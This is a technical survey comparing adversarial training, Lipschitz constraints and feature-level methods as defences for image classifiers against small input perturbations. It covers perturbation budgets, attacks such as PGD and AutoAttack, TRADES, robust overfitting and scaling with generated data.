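# Adversarial training, Lipschitz constraints and supervised contrastive learning compared as defences against small input perturbations

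## Small perturbations and how robustness to them is measured

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture altered very slightly so that the classifier assigns it to a wrong class. The change can be far too small for a person to notice. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made a network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. The network had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

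Most attempts to remove this weakness through training fall into three families. Adversarial training trains the network on perturbed pictures. Other methods act on the network's internal features. Supervised contrastive learning, for example, pulls the features of same-class pictures together and pushes those of different classes apart. Lipschitz constraints limit how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. Ranking these methods requires deciding what counts as a small change and how to test whether any such change makes the network misclassify a picture. These choices vary between papers, so their headline numbers are harder to compare than they look.

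### The classifier and the altered input

The network receives a picture as a vector x of pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In CIFAR-10, the dataset used in most experiments in this field, each picture belongs to one of ten classes and has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels, so x has 3,072 entries. The feature extractor, meaning all the layers but the last, turns x into a feature vector. The head, usually a single linear layer, turns that vector into one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score, and the margin is the gap between that score and the next highest. During training, the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss measures the network's error as the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class.

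An adversarial example for a picture x with correct class y is a valid picture x + δ, where δ belongs to a permitted set of small changes and the classifier gives its highest score at x + δ to a class other than y.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear score w·x to explain how a tiny δ can change a model's output substantially. Adding δ changes the score by w·δ. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, the score rises most when every entry moves by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight. The rise is then ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmn for n inputs with an average absolute weight of m. The change to the score therefore grows with n even though no pixel changes by more than ε. They tested this on a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a dataset of greyscale digits, and its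 error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its expected product with any fixed weight vector is zero, so its contributions tend to cancel. Testing with random noise is therefore a poor guide to the worst case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one random draw in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

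### Norms and budgets

A perturbation budget consists of a norm, which measures the size of δ, and a limit ε on that size. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel value. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … ). The pictures within ε of x form a ball around x in 3,072 dimensions, which is a cube for l-infinity and round for l2.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets the perturbation budgets for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2. (8/255 is eight of the 255 steps between zero and full intensity in an 8-bit image.) Work on provably robust Lipschitz networks commonly uses a smaller l2 budget of 36/255, or 0.141.

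These numbers look as if they sat on one scale, and they do not. Suppose every one of the 3,072 values moves by the full 8/255. The l2 length of that change is

(8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 0.0314 × 55.4 ≈ 1.74,

about 12 times the l2 budget of 36/255 and about 3.5 times the budget of 0.5. One might conclude that the l-infinity ball is simply the bigger of the two. But take a single pixel value and move it by 36/255, leaving the rest alone. The l2 length is 36/255, within budget, while the l-infinity size is 4.5 times what 8/255 allows. Neither ball contains the other.

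Robustness in one norm guarantees only a little robustness in the other. The largest l-infinity ball that fits inside the l2 ball of radius 36/255 has radius (36/255)/55.4, or about 0.65/255, which is less than one intensity step per value. In the other direction, resistance to every l-infinity change up to 8/255 guarantees resistance to l2 changes only up to 8/255, or 0.031, because an l2 change may be concentrated in a single value.

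Scores measured in the l-infinity and l2 balls therefore cannot be compared directly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested two CIFAR-10 networks from one research group, each in the norm it was trained for. Under attack, the l-infinity network classified 49.25% of test images correctly at 8/255, and the l2 network 69.24% at 0.5. The twenty-point difference does not show that the l2 network is more robust, because the attacker could choose from a different set of perturbed images in each test.

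Researchers disagree about whether 8/255 is small. The leaderboard's limits follow a convention in the literature that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. An l-infinity limit above 0.5 breaks that convention because it lets an attacker turn any picture into uniform grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 makes the benchmark unrealistically strong, because at that size the standard attacks alter images so much that even simple detection algorithms spot nearly all of them. This objection matters for someone who can put a detector in front of the classifier, although an attacker who knows about the detector can try to evade both. It matters less for measuring whether the classifier's decision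 is stable.

Carlini and colleagues concede that norm balls poorly match real threats. They defend them only because a network that fails inside such a ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Failing the test is much stronger evidence about a network's robustness than passing it.

### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. True robust accuracy matters more here. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that the network classifies an input correctly and that no change within the budget alters the decision. Nobody can compute it for networks of useful size. Computing it is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so the running time of every known general method grows extremely fast with network size. Researchers instead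 estimate upper and lower bounds on it.

Attacked accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after an attack has been run on each one. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. For a Lipschitz network, the proof needs only the margin and the known cap on the network's rate of change, so certifying an image takes one forward pass.

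For a fixed network, test set and budget, true robust accuracy must lie between the two. An image with a valid proof has no adversarial example in the ball, so it counts towards true robust accuracy. An image with no adversarial example in the ball survives every attack, so it counts towards attacked accuracy. Hence

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy.

The width of the interval depends on the network, the attack and the certification method. One of the MNIST networks that Croce and Hein attacked, at an l-infinity budget of 0.3, was proven robust on 93.32% of the test images and withstood their attacks on 93.96%, which leaves about 64 of the 10,000 images undecided. The interval is far wider for most networks that weren't trained to be certified, because their robustness is hard to prove and not because they are fragile. As Brau and colleagues stress, a network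 can be hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it, and a linear classifier is trivial to certify even when its margins are so thin that the certificates are of little use.

Attacked accuracy overstates a network's robustness when the attack is weak, whereas certified accuracy understates it when the proof is weak. A certificate guarantees only that the decision is stable, so a network that misclassifies x may be provably wrong throughout the ball. For this reason, certified accuracy counts only correctly classified images.

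### How attacks search for a perturbation

A network's measured accuracy under attack depends on how good the attack is. Evaluations usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network and all its weights and can compute gradients, which give the direction to move each pixel to raise the loss fastest. This knowledge makes attacks much stronger. Mądry and colleagues found that perturbations computed on the network under test reduced its accuracy to 50.0%, while perturbations computed with the same method on a separately trained copy reduced it only to 64.2%.

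The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, due to Goodfellow and colleagues. It treats the loss L as a linear function near x and then applies the argument given above for linear scores:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)).

FGSM moves every pixel value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient at that pixel. For logistic regression, this is the worst perturbation in the l-infinity ball. For a deep network, the gradient's direction changes within the ball, so the gradient at x can poorly predict the loss at the edge. FGSM requires one forward and one backward pass. Carlini and colleagues advise against using it as the only test.

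Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one long step by many short ones and looks up the gradient again after each:

1. Start from x, or from a random point in the ball around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move each value by a step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project back into the budget. For l-infinity this means clipping each value to within ε of its original, and to the range from 0 to 1.
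4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

For an l2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself for a chosen length, and the projection shortens any change longer than ε to length ε. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 for a budget of 8/255, and used twenty such steps as their hardest test on CIFAR-10. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were nearly all alike, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture holds up fairly well for the network they trained, but badly for some others.

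The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. FGSM and PGD fix the budget and raise the loss; Carlini and Wagner fix the outcome, a chosen wrong class t, and minimise the size of the change. Their l2 version minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( highest score among the classes other than t − score of t, −κ ).

With κ = 0, the setting they used, f reaches zero exactly when the score for t equals the highest score among the other classes. They write each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which keeps it between 0 and 1 for any w, and optimise over w. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and causing misclassification. If c is too low the attack fails, and if it is too high misclassification dominates the search and the change ends up larger than necessary, so they use bisection to look for the smallest c that works. In their comparison of objectives they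 ran 20 rounds of bisection with 10,000 optimisation steps in each. This is slow, but it gives the length of the perturbation found for each image, and attacked accuracy at any ε is the share of images whose length exceeds ε.

The l-infinity version needs a different method because that norm depends only on the largest entry of δ, which gives the optimiser almost no information. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes how the attack uses a threshold and lowers it in rounds until no solution remains. In tables of l-infinity results, "CW" often means PGD with the Carlini-Wagner objective in place of cross-entropy, rather than this attack. Mądry and colleagues used it in that sense.

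PGD requires the user to choose a step size and a loss, and either can be chosen badly. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove those choices. Two of its four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which starts with a step size of 2ε and adds some momentum from the previous move. At set checkpoints (after 22 and 41 of 100 iterations, then at shorter intervals), it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last checkpoint. After each halving, it resumes from the point with the highest loss so far.

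One version of Auto-PGD uses cross-entropy. The other uses a new objective, the difference of logits ratio, whose basic form is

−(score of the correct class − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

The denominator keeps the ratio unchanged when all of a network's scores are multiplied by the same positive number. Cross-entropy lacks this property. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 changes no decisions, but it brings the softmax probability of the top class so close to 1 that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, leaving PGD with no gradient to follow. On one CIFAR-10 network with this problem, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy only from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%. Auto-PGD with the ratio, aimed at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, lowered it to 41.16%.

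The other two parts are FAB and Square Attack. FAB, like Carlini-Wagner, minimises the size of the perturbation, using a linear approximation of the boundary between the correct class and a target class. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that help the attack. In the standard procedure, the four attacks run in sequence, each on the images the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

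The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, shows how far the choice of attack alone moves the result:

| Attack | Accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 87.3% | Mądry and colleagues |
| FGSM | 56.1% | Mądry and colleagues |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | Mądry and colleagues |
| PGD with Carlini-Wagner objective, 30 steps | 46.8% | Mądry and colleagues |
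| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | Mądry and colleagues |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% | Croce and Hein |

Croce and Hein measured a clean accuracy of 87.14%, so the first and last rows may not refer to identical weights. The strongest single attack in AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 44.28%. The combination lowers it slightly further because different attacks succeed on different images. AutoAttack's result is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and colleagues list a lower figure on the leaderboard whenever another attack achieves one.

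### What a comparison on the same footing requires

If one paper reports 55% for method A and another reports 50% for method B, the five-point difference is evidence about the methods only if much else is equal.

A comparison of defences should first control for the network, because its size alone can affect the result. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could fail to learn and predict the same class for every input, while larger ones learned. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) give an example of a controlled comparison in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. They combine each of three heads with each of two feature extractors, one ordinary and one with a Lipschitz penalty, and run the same attacks on all six combinations, so that either component can be varied while the other stays fixed.

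The training data must match as well. Croce and colleagues flag entries that use extra data because the extra data gives a clear advantage in both clean and attacked accuracy. Two networks from one paper were near the top of their 2021 leaderboard, at 66.56% with extra data and 64.58% without. The networks also differ in depth, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

Methods have to be compared under the same norm and perturbation budget. Even then, if one method trains for l-infinity and the other for l2, any single test norm favours one of them. It is fair either to train both for the test norm or to report results under both norms and accept that there may be no overall winner.

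Networks should be compared under the same attack, but that attack may be stronger against one network than another. Croce and Hein tested a network that scored 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under Auto-PGD with their ratio objective. In a comparison that used only cross-entropy, it would have beaten every sound defence in their CIFAR-10 table. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to adapt the attack to each defence and to check that more iterations would not lower the score further. A defence also should not get credit for making attacks slower. If two networks are equally robust but one takes ten seconds to attack and the other takes one, robustness "*has not increased*", in the words of *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

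Tuning effort and compute matter in training too. A new method tuned over many settings has an advantage over a baseline run once with default values. Adversarial training with seven-step PGD needs seven extra forward and backward passes for every batch, so two methods trained for the same number of epochs can differ eightfold in computation. Reports should give clean accuracy beside every robust score, because a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable but only 10% accurate on CIFAR-10 by all three measures.

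Finally, the accuracies must be of the same kind. Papers on Lipschitz networks tend to report certified accuracy and papers on adversarial training report attacked accuracy, and the inequality above allows only one inference between the two. If A's certified accuracy exceeds B's attacked accuracy, on the same test images and at the same norm and budget, then A is more robust on those images, and no later attack or proof can change that. If A's certified accuracy is lower, the comparison does not show which network is more robust. It is easy to attack the certified network as well and compare the two attacked accuracies.

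## Training on perturbed inputs

Adversarial training lowers the loss on perturbed images rather than on the unmodified images used in ordinary training. An attack recomputes the perturbations against the current network throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM perturbations in 2014. Mądry and colleagues replaced FGSM with PGD and formulated the objective that most later versions modify.

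### The min-max objective

Let θ stand for the network's weights and S for the set of permitted changes. Mądry and colleagues look for the weights that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over pictures x and their classes y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: for fixed weights, find the change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the usual training problem, except that it concerns the loss left after the attack. If S contains only the zero change, the objective reduces to ordinary training.

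An inner maximum below ln 2, or about 0.693, would prove that the network is robust on that picture. When the cross-entropy loss is below ln 2, the correct class has a probability above one half, so no change within the ball could cause a misclassification. For a linear score, the maximum has a formula, which FGSM uses. Nobody can compute the maximum for a deep network of useful size, so training uses the highest loss PGD finds, which may be lower than the true maximum.

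### One training step

With the settings Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a single step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training pictures with their labels, and crop and flip them at random.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run seven-step PGD on each picture from a random starting point in the ball.
3. Put the perturbed pictures in place of the originals, keep the original labels, and compute the average loss.
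4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, treating the perturbations as constants, and move the weights a short way against it.
5. Discard the perturbations and go on to the next batch.

A perturbation that fooled the network in one epoch, or pass through the training set, may no longer fool it in the next because the weights have changed. Perturbations are therefore recomputed in each epoch, and since this gives every picture a new random start, one start per picture is enough during training.

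Adversarial training requires a network with more capacity than ordinary training does, because the network must correctly classify every point in a cube around each picture. On MNIST, an easy dataset, Mądry and colleagues kept doubling the size of a small network and found that the value of the min-max objective fell as the network grew. After ordinary training, their full-sized network classified 99.2% of test digits correctly, but FGSM with a budget of 0.3 reduced that to 6.4%. After adversarial training, it still classified 89.3% correctly under 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts.

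### Why an approximate maximum gives no guarantee

Step 4 treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is continuously differentiable and the perturbation truly maximises it. The gradient at that perturbation then gives a direction for changing the weights that lowers the maximum loss.

Neither condition holds here. The loss has kinks because the units in these networks switch abruptly between zero and a linear response, and PGD returns only an approximate maximiser. The approximation seems the more serious problem. Suppose the loss has two peaks within the ball, one at 2.0 and one at 1.5, and PGD finds the lower one. The weight update then lowers the peak at 1.5, which reduces the training loss, but the worst-case loss of 2.0 may stay the same or even rise.

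Because of the same gap, the proof sketched above fails when PGD is used to estimate the maximum loss. PGD gives only a lower bound on the true maximum, so the loss may be much higher elsewhere in the ball even when PGD finds a value below ln 2. Adversarial training alone therefore produces networks with a measured accuracy under attack but no certified accuracy.

Mądry and colleagues offer experimental evidence instead of a guarantee. In their restart experiment, PGD ended at nearly the same loss from every starting point. The loss peaks it found were far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions, and the loss dipped on the line between them. If peaks of similar height are typical, it matters little which one PGD reaches in a given epoch, and the loss on perturbed training images did fall steadily. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher peaks could exist where gradient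 methods rarely reach. Their evidence also concerns a seven-step search, and a weaker inner search can fail completely, as single-step training does.

### TRADES and the price in clean accuracy

Plain adversarial training computes its loss only on perturbed pictures, and clean accuracy suffers. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with ordinary training but 87.3% with PGD training. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a loss called TRADES that makes this price adjustable. They begin by splitting the error under attack in two:

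robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of unperturbed inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so a permitted perturbation can move them across it.

A toy example shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Let x be a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the correct class alternate between negative and positive on successive intervals of length ε. A classifier that follows the true classes has no natural error, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but perturbations don't change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%. Photographs may not resemble this example. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off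 of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, cite work arguing that the benchmark datasets permit both accuracy and robustness. If so, the training methods would be responsible for the trade-off.

The TRADES loss for a picture x with class y is

cross-entropy(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ in the ball of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ).

Here f(x) is the vector of class scores and p(x) is the vector of softmax probabilities. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σₖ pₖ(x) · log( pₖ(x) / pₖ(x′) ) over the classes k, which is zero when the two predictions agree and grows as they differ more. The order of the two predictions varies between papers, and Zhang and colleagues allow both. They write 1/λ in place of β.

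TRADES trains the model to give a perturbed picture the same prediction as the unperturbed one, even if that prediction is wrong, whereas the plain min-max objective trains it to give the perturbed picture the correct label. Only the cross-entropy term in TRADES uses the label. The inner loop uses PGD to maximise the divergence between the two predictions. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at x′ = x, so PGD would get stuck if it started there. The algorithm therefore adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 before the first step.

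The weight β sets how much clean accuracy the training gives up for stability. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network of 18 layers, on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and attacked it with 20-step PGD at an l-infinity budget of 0.031, which is almost 8/255:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
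| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β rises, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in accuracy under attack. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18.2, while going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points for a gain of only 6.0. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by a quarter of a point.

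Zhang and colleagues then trained a WideResNet-34-10, a network with 34 layers and ten times the standard width, with β = 6. It reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% under 20-step PGD, against 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues under the same attack. Raising the number of PGD steps to 1,000 took off only another 0.18 points, which looks reassuring. AutoAttack gives a more sober picture. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, retrained TRADES and several relatives on CIFAR-10, using 10-step PGD for training and a budget of 8/255:

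| Training method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-34-10, clean | WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 83.77% | 42.42% | 86.06% | 46.26% |
| TRADES | 81.25% | 48.54% | 84.33% | 51.75% |
| MART | 82.15% | 47.83% | 86.10% | 49.11% |
| LBGAT | 85.00% | 48.85% | 88.19% | 52.56% |

MART gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies. LBGAT trains a second, ordinary network alongside the robust one and pulls the robust network's predictions on perturbed images towards the ordinary network's predictions on clean ones. On the larger network, TRADES leads plain adversarial training by 5.5 points under AutoAttack, while the original paper reported a lead of 9.6 points under PGD. The two comparisons use different weights as well as different attacks, so we cannot tell how much each contributes to the smaller lead.

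The ranking of the methods also depends on the dataset. Waseda and colleagues tested them on Imagenette, a set of higher-resolution photographs from ten easy ImageNet classes. Plain adversarial training reached 84.58% accuracy on clean images and 52.25% under AutoAttack, while TRADES reached 79.21% and 53.98%. MART, which trailed TRADES on CIFAR-10, outperformed it on both measures here, with 84.07% and 59.89%.

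Other methods try to preserve accuracy on clean images without changing the loss function. Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*, argue that a single fixed ε is too large for images near the decision boundary. They run PGD once, then do a binary search along the straight line between the clean image and the perturbed one. The search finds the point furthest from the clean image at which the highest class score exceeds the correct class's score by no more than a set margin. It needs only forward passes, so it adds little computation. The upper limit on ε rises from epoch to epoch.

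Bai and colleagues mix the output probabilities of two already trained classifiers, one standard and one robust. This works because the robust classifier is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A small additional network adjusts the mixture for each image. On CIFAR-100, the combination reached 85.21% accuracy on clean images and 38.72% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was ten percentage points above the highest then on RobustBench. Part of that gain comes from extra data, since the standard classifier can be pre-trained on much larger image collections.

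### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that training for too long does considerable harm in adversarial training, though it seldom does in ordinary deep learning. After a certain point, the network keeps improving against attacks on the training images while its accuracy against attacks on test images falls. They found this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, under both l-infinity and l2 budgets.

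The remedy is early stopping, which means attacking a held-out set of images at intervals during training and keeping the weights that were most accurate under attack. Rice and colleagues report that this alone matched the gains of almost all the recent improvements on adversarial training. Their finding casts doubt on many comparisons from those years. If a new loss overfits less and both networks are taken from the last epoch, the new loss will look better because the baseline was trained for too long. This may explain some of the advantage that TRADES and related methods have over plain adversarial training.

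Rice and colleagues also tried several standard methods for reducing overfitting, including regularisation and data augmentation, but none of them alone did significantly better than early stopping.

### The collapse of single-step training

FGSM training needs one gradient per image for the attack, while PGD training needs seven or ten, so researchers have tried hard to make FGSM work. It typically fails suddenly, with accuracy against PGD dropping to 0% within a short time, even on the training images. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named this failure "catastrophic overfitting". In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), FGSM training without early stopping ended with 0.00% accuracy under attack, while 10-step PGD training under the same conditions reached 50.48%.

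The failure stems from FGSM's linear approximation of the loss. This approximation is often good at small budgets, where Mądry and colleagues found FGSM a reasonable training attack. At larger budgets, the network can lower its training loss by curving the loss so that the gradient at x leads to a harmless corner of the cube. Adversarial examples remain elsewhere in the cube, but FGSM no longer finds them. The network therefore looks robust when training is monitored with FGSM, and only a multi-step attack exposes the failure.

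Starting FGSM from a random point in the l∞ ball helps, though people disagree about why. One early hypothesis was that it makes the training perturbations more diverse. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* rejects this and attributes the benefit to shorter perturbations. Plain FGSM always produces a perturbation of the greatest l2 length that the ball allows, which is 1.74 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A random start can lower the bound on the expected length by a factor of √3, to about 1.00. The linear approximation is more accurate for shorter perturbations. If this explanation is right, a random start should only postpone the collapse, and it does fail at larger ε. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from the 20th epoch to the 70th.

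*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) emphasizes recovery from collapse. Training with a random start collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches. FGSM training without a random start collapsed several times, but a few batches of PGD training after each collapse let it recover, and the final model was robust. The experiment shows that a random start isn't necessary, but it doesn't refute the explanation based on perturbation length, since the PGD batches correct the same poor approximation in another way.

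Most of the remedies improve the single step:

- N-FGSM uses stronger noise at the start and drops the projection back into the ball.
- GradAlign adds a penalty when the loss gradients at the clean and the perturbed picture point in different directions, which discourages the curvature directly.
- FGSM-MEP starts each perturbation from information kept from earlier epochs.
- FGSM-SDI learns a starting perturbation for each picture.

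The crudest remedy for catastrophic overfitting is to measure PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stop training when it drops sharply. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) argues that such methods still don't adequately explain why the overfitting happens. Multi-step PGD remains the usual choice when the goal is the highest robust accuracy.

### Larger networks, averaged weights and more pictures

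Larger networks account for a modest part of the progress. In the comparison by Waseda and colleagues, moving from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-34-10 raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.8 points for plain adversarial training and 3.2 for TRADES.

Perturbing or averaging the weights during training can also improve robustness. Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu, Xia and Wang introduced in 2020, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the adversarial loss, computes the update there, and then undoes the shift. The aim is to find weights that still work well after small changes. Weight averaging is simpler. It keeps an average of the weights during training and uses that average for prediction. When Waseda and colleagues added weight averaging to their own method on WideResNet-34-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.77% to 54.03%, and clean accuracy fell from 90.89%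 to 90.06%.

The largest gains came with more training images. Robust classification typically needs far more of them than ordinary classification, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000. Unlabelled images can help meet this need, because the divergence term in TRADES needs no label. In robust self-training, an ordinary classifier first learns from the labelled images and assigns provisional labels to the rest. A TRADES-like loss is then used to train the robust network on all of them. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives a version in which the robust network is trained to match, on a perturbed unlabelled image, the ordinary classifier's prediction on the clean one. Because the ordinary classifier is more accurate, this counteracts the loss of clean accuracy.

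With generated pictures, researchers no longer needed to collect extra training data. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into new ones. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* (Ouyang, Xie and Cheng, 2023) reports that an earlier team generated 100 million CIFAR-10 pictures with such a model and achieved the highest accuracy under attack at the time, but generation alone took more than 99 GPU days. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer model that produces better pictures and needs only about 20 denoising steps for each. On CIFAR-10, this gave 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% accuracy under attack at 8/255, the latter 4.58 points above the previous record. Accuracy under attack reached 42.67% on CIFAR-100, a gain of 8.03 points,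 and 84.86% on CIFAR-10 with an l2 budget of 0.5, a gain of 4.44 points.

These networks used no outside images, yet they beat earlier ones that did. The TRADES reproduction on WideResNet-34-10 reached 84.33% clean accuracy and 51.75% accuracy under attack, and these networks improved on those figures by about 9 and 19 points. The networks differ in more than their training data, including in size, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to the generator. It does show that a given level of robustness does not require a fixed loss of clean accuracy.

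A generator can help even when it has learned from the same dataset. One plausible reason is that it reduces robust overfitting, since a network that is rarely trained on the same image twice has little chance to memorise it. Ouyang and colleagues offer another reason in a simplified model, where two classes form Gaussian clouds around μ and −μ and the classifier is linear. For clean accuracy, the best generated data has its class centres at ±cμ, with c as large as possible. For accuracy under an l-infinity attack, the best centres are ±c(μ − ε·1), where 1 is the vector of ones. The attacker can shift every entry by ε, so only the part of the signal that remains after this shift is worth amplifying. In this model, the best generator for robust training exaggerates the difference between the classes rather than copying the real distribution. The model doesn't show whether this carries over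 to deep networks.

### How far scale can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how much further this recipe could go. They trained WideResNets with between 6 and 316 million weights, using the TRADES loss with β = 5, 10-step PGD and weight averaging. The training sets held between 5 and 100 million generated pictures of seven different qualities. They measured quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures that is zero for a perfect match. To the losses under attack they fitted a formula that amounts to

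loss = A/Nᵃ + B(1 + FID)ᶜ/Dᵇ + E(1 + FID)ᵈ,

with N the number of weights, D the number of training pictures and the other letters constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. The third is a floor that neither can lower, and better pictures bring it down.

The best way to divide extra computation between network size and dataset size also depends on the quality of the generated pictures. With the worst generator (FID 35.54), a tenfold increase in computation is best used on a network about 5.4 times as large and a dataset 1.9 times as large. With one of the best (FID 1.76), the factors are about 3.6 and 2.7. By these rules, the earlier record holders had used more computation than their scores required. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the result of Wang and colleagues with 20% less training computation. With more computation and 300 million generated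 pictures, their best network reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous best of 71.07%. A change of architecture had produced that earlier figure, adding 0.38 points to the 70.69% before it.

The formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the 74% network. The details of this prediction deserve little trust, because it extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude and assumes that the training method stays the same. The conclusion that more scale alone will improve accuracy very little is more reliable, because it is based on the slope near the measured range.

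Bartoldson and colleagues then showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. From this small study they estimate that human accuracy on AutoAttack's pictures is also about 90%, because roughly one perturbed picture in ten no longer fits its original label. If so, more than a third of the network's remaining errors at 8/255 count as errors only because the label is assumed, by convention, to stay the same throughout the ball. That supports the complaint that this budget is too large, though for a different reason than that the attacks are detectable. It also means that the network's 74% should not be judged against 100%.

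Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress needs better algorithms and architectures more than larger training runs. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) changes the algorithm by using the diffusion model's internal features, which are already partly robust, as well as its generated images. The method adds a loss term that aligns the classifier's features with the diffusion model's during adversarial training. The paper reports consistent improvements across datasets and settings, beyond those from generated images alone.

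## Perturbing or matching hidden features

An input perturbation can change a prediction only by changing the features that reach the head. Several training methods therefore apply an adversarial loss to the hidden features, also called latent features. To describe these methods, we split the network into two parts at some layer. The first part, h, turns a picture x into the activations h(x), which are the outputs of that layer's units. The second part, g, turns those activations into class scores, so the whole network is f(x) = g(h(x)).

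Latent adversarial training leaves the picture alone and perturbs the activations. It looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(g(h(x) + δ), y) ].

The limit r is the latent budget. PGD can search for δ just as it searches for a change to the pixels, and the weight update then passes through both g and h.

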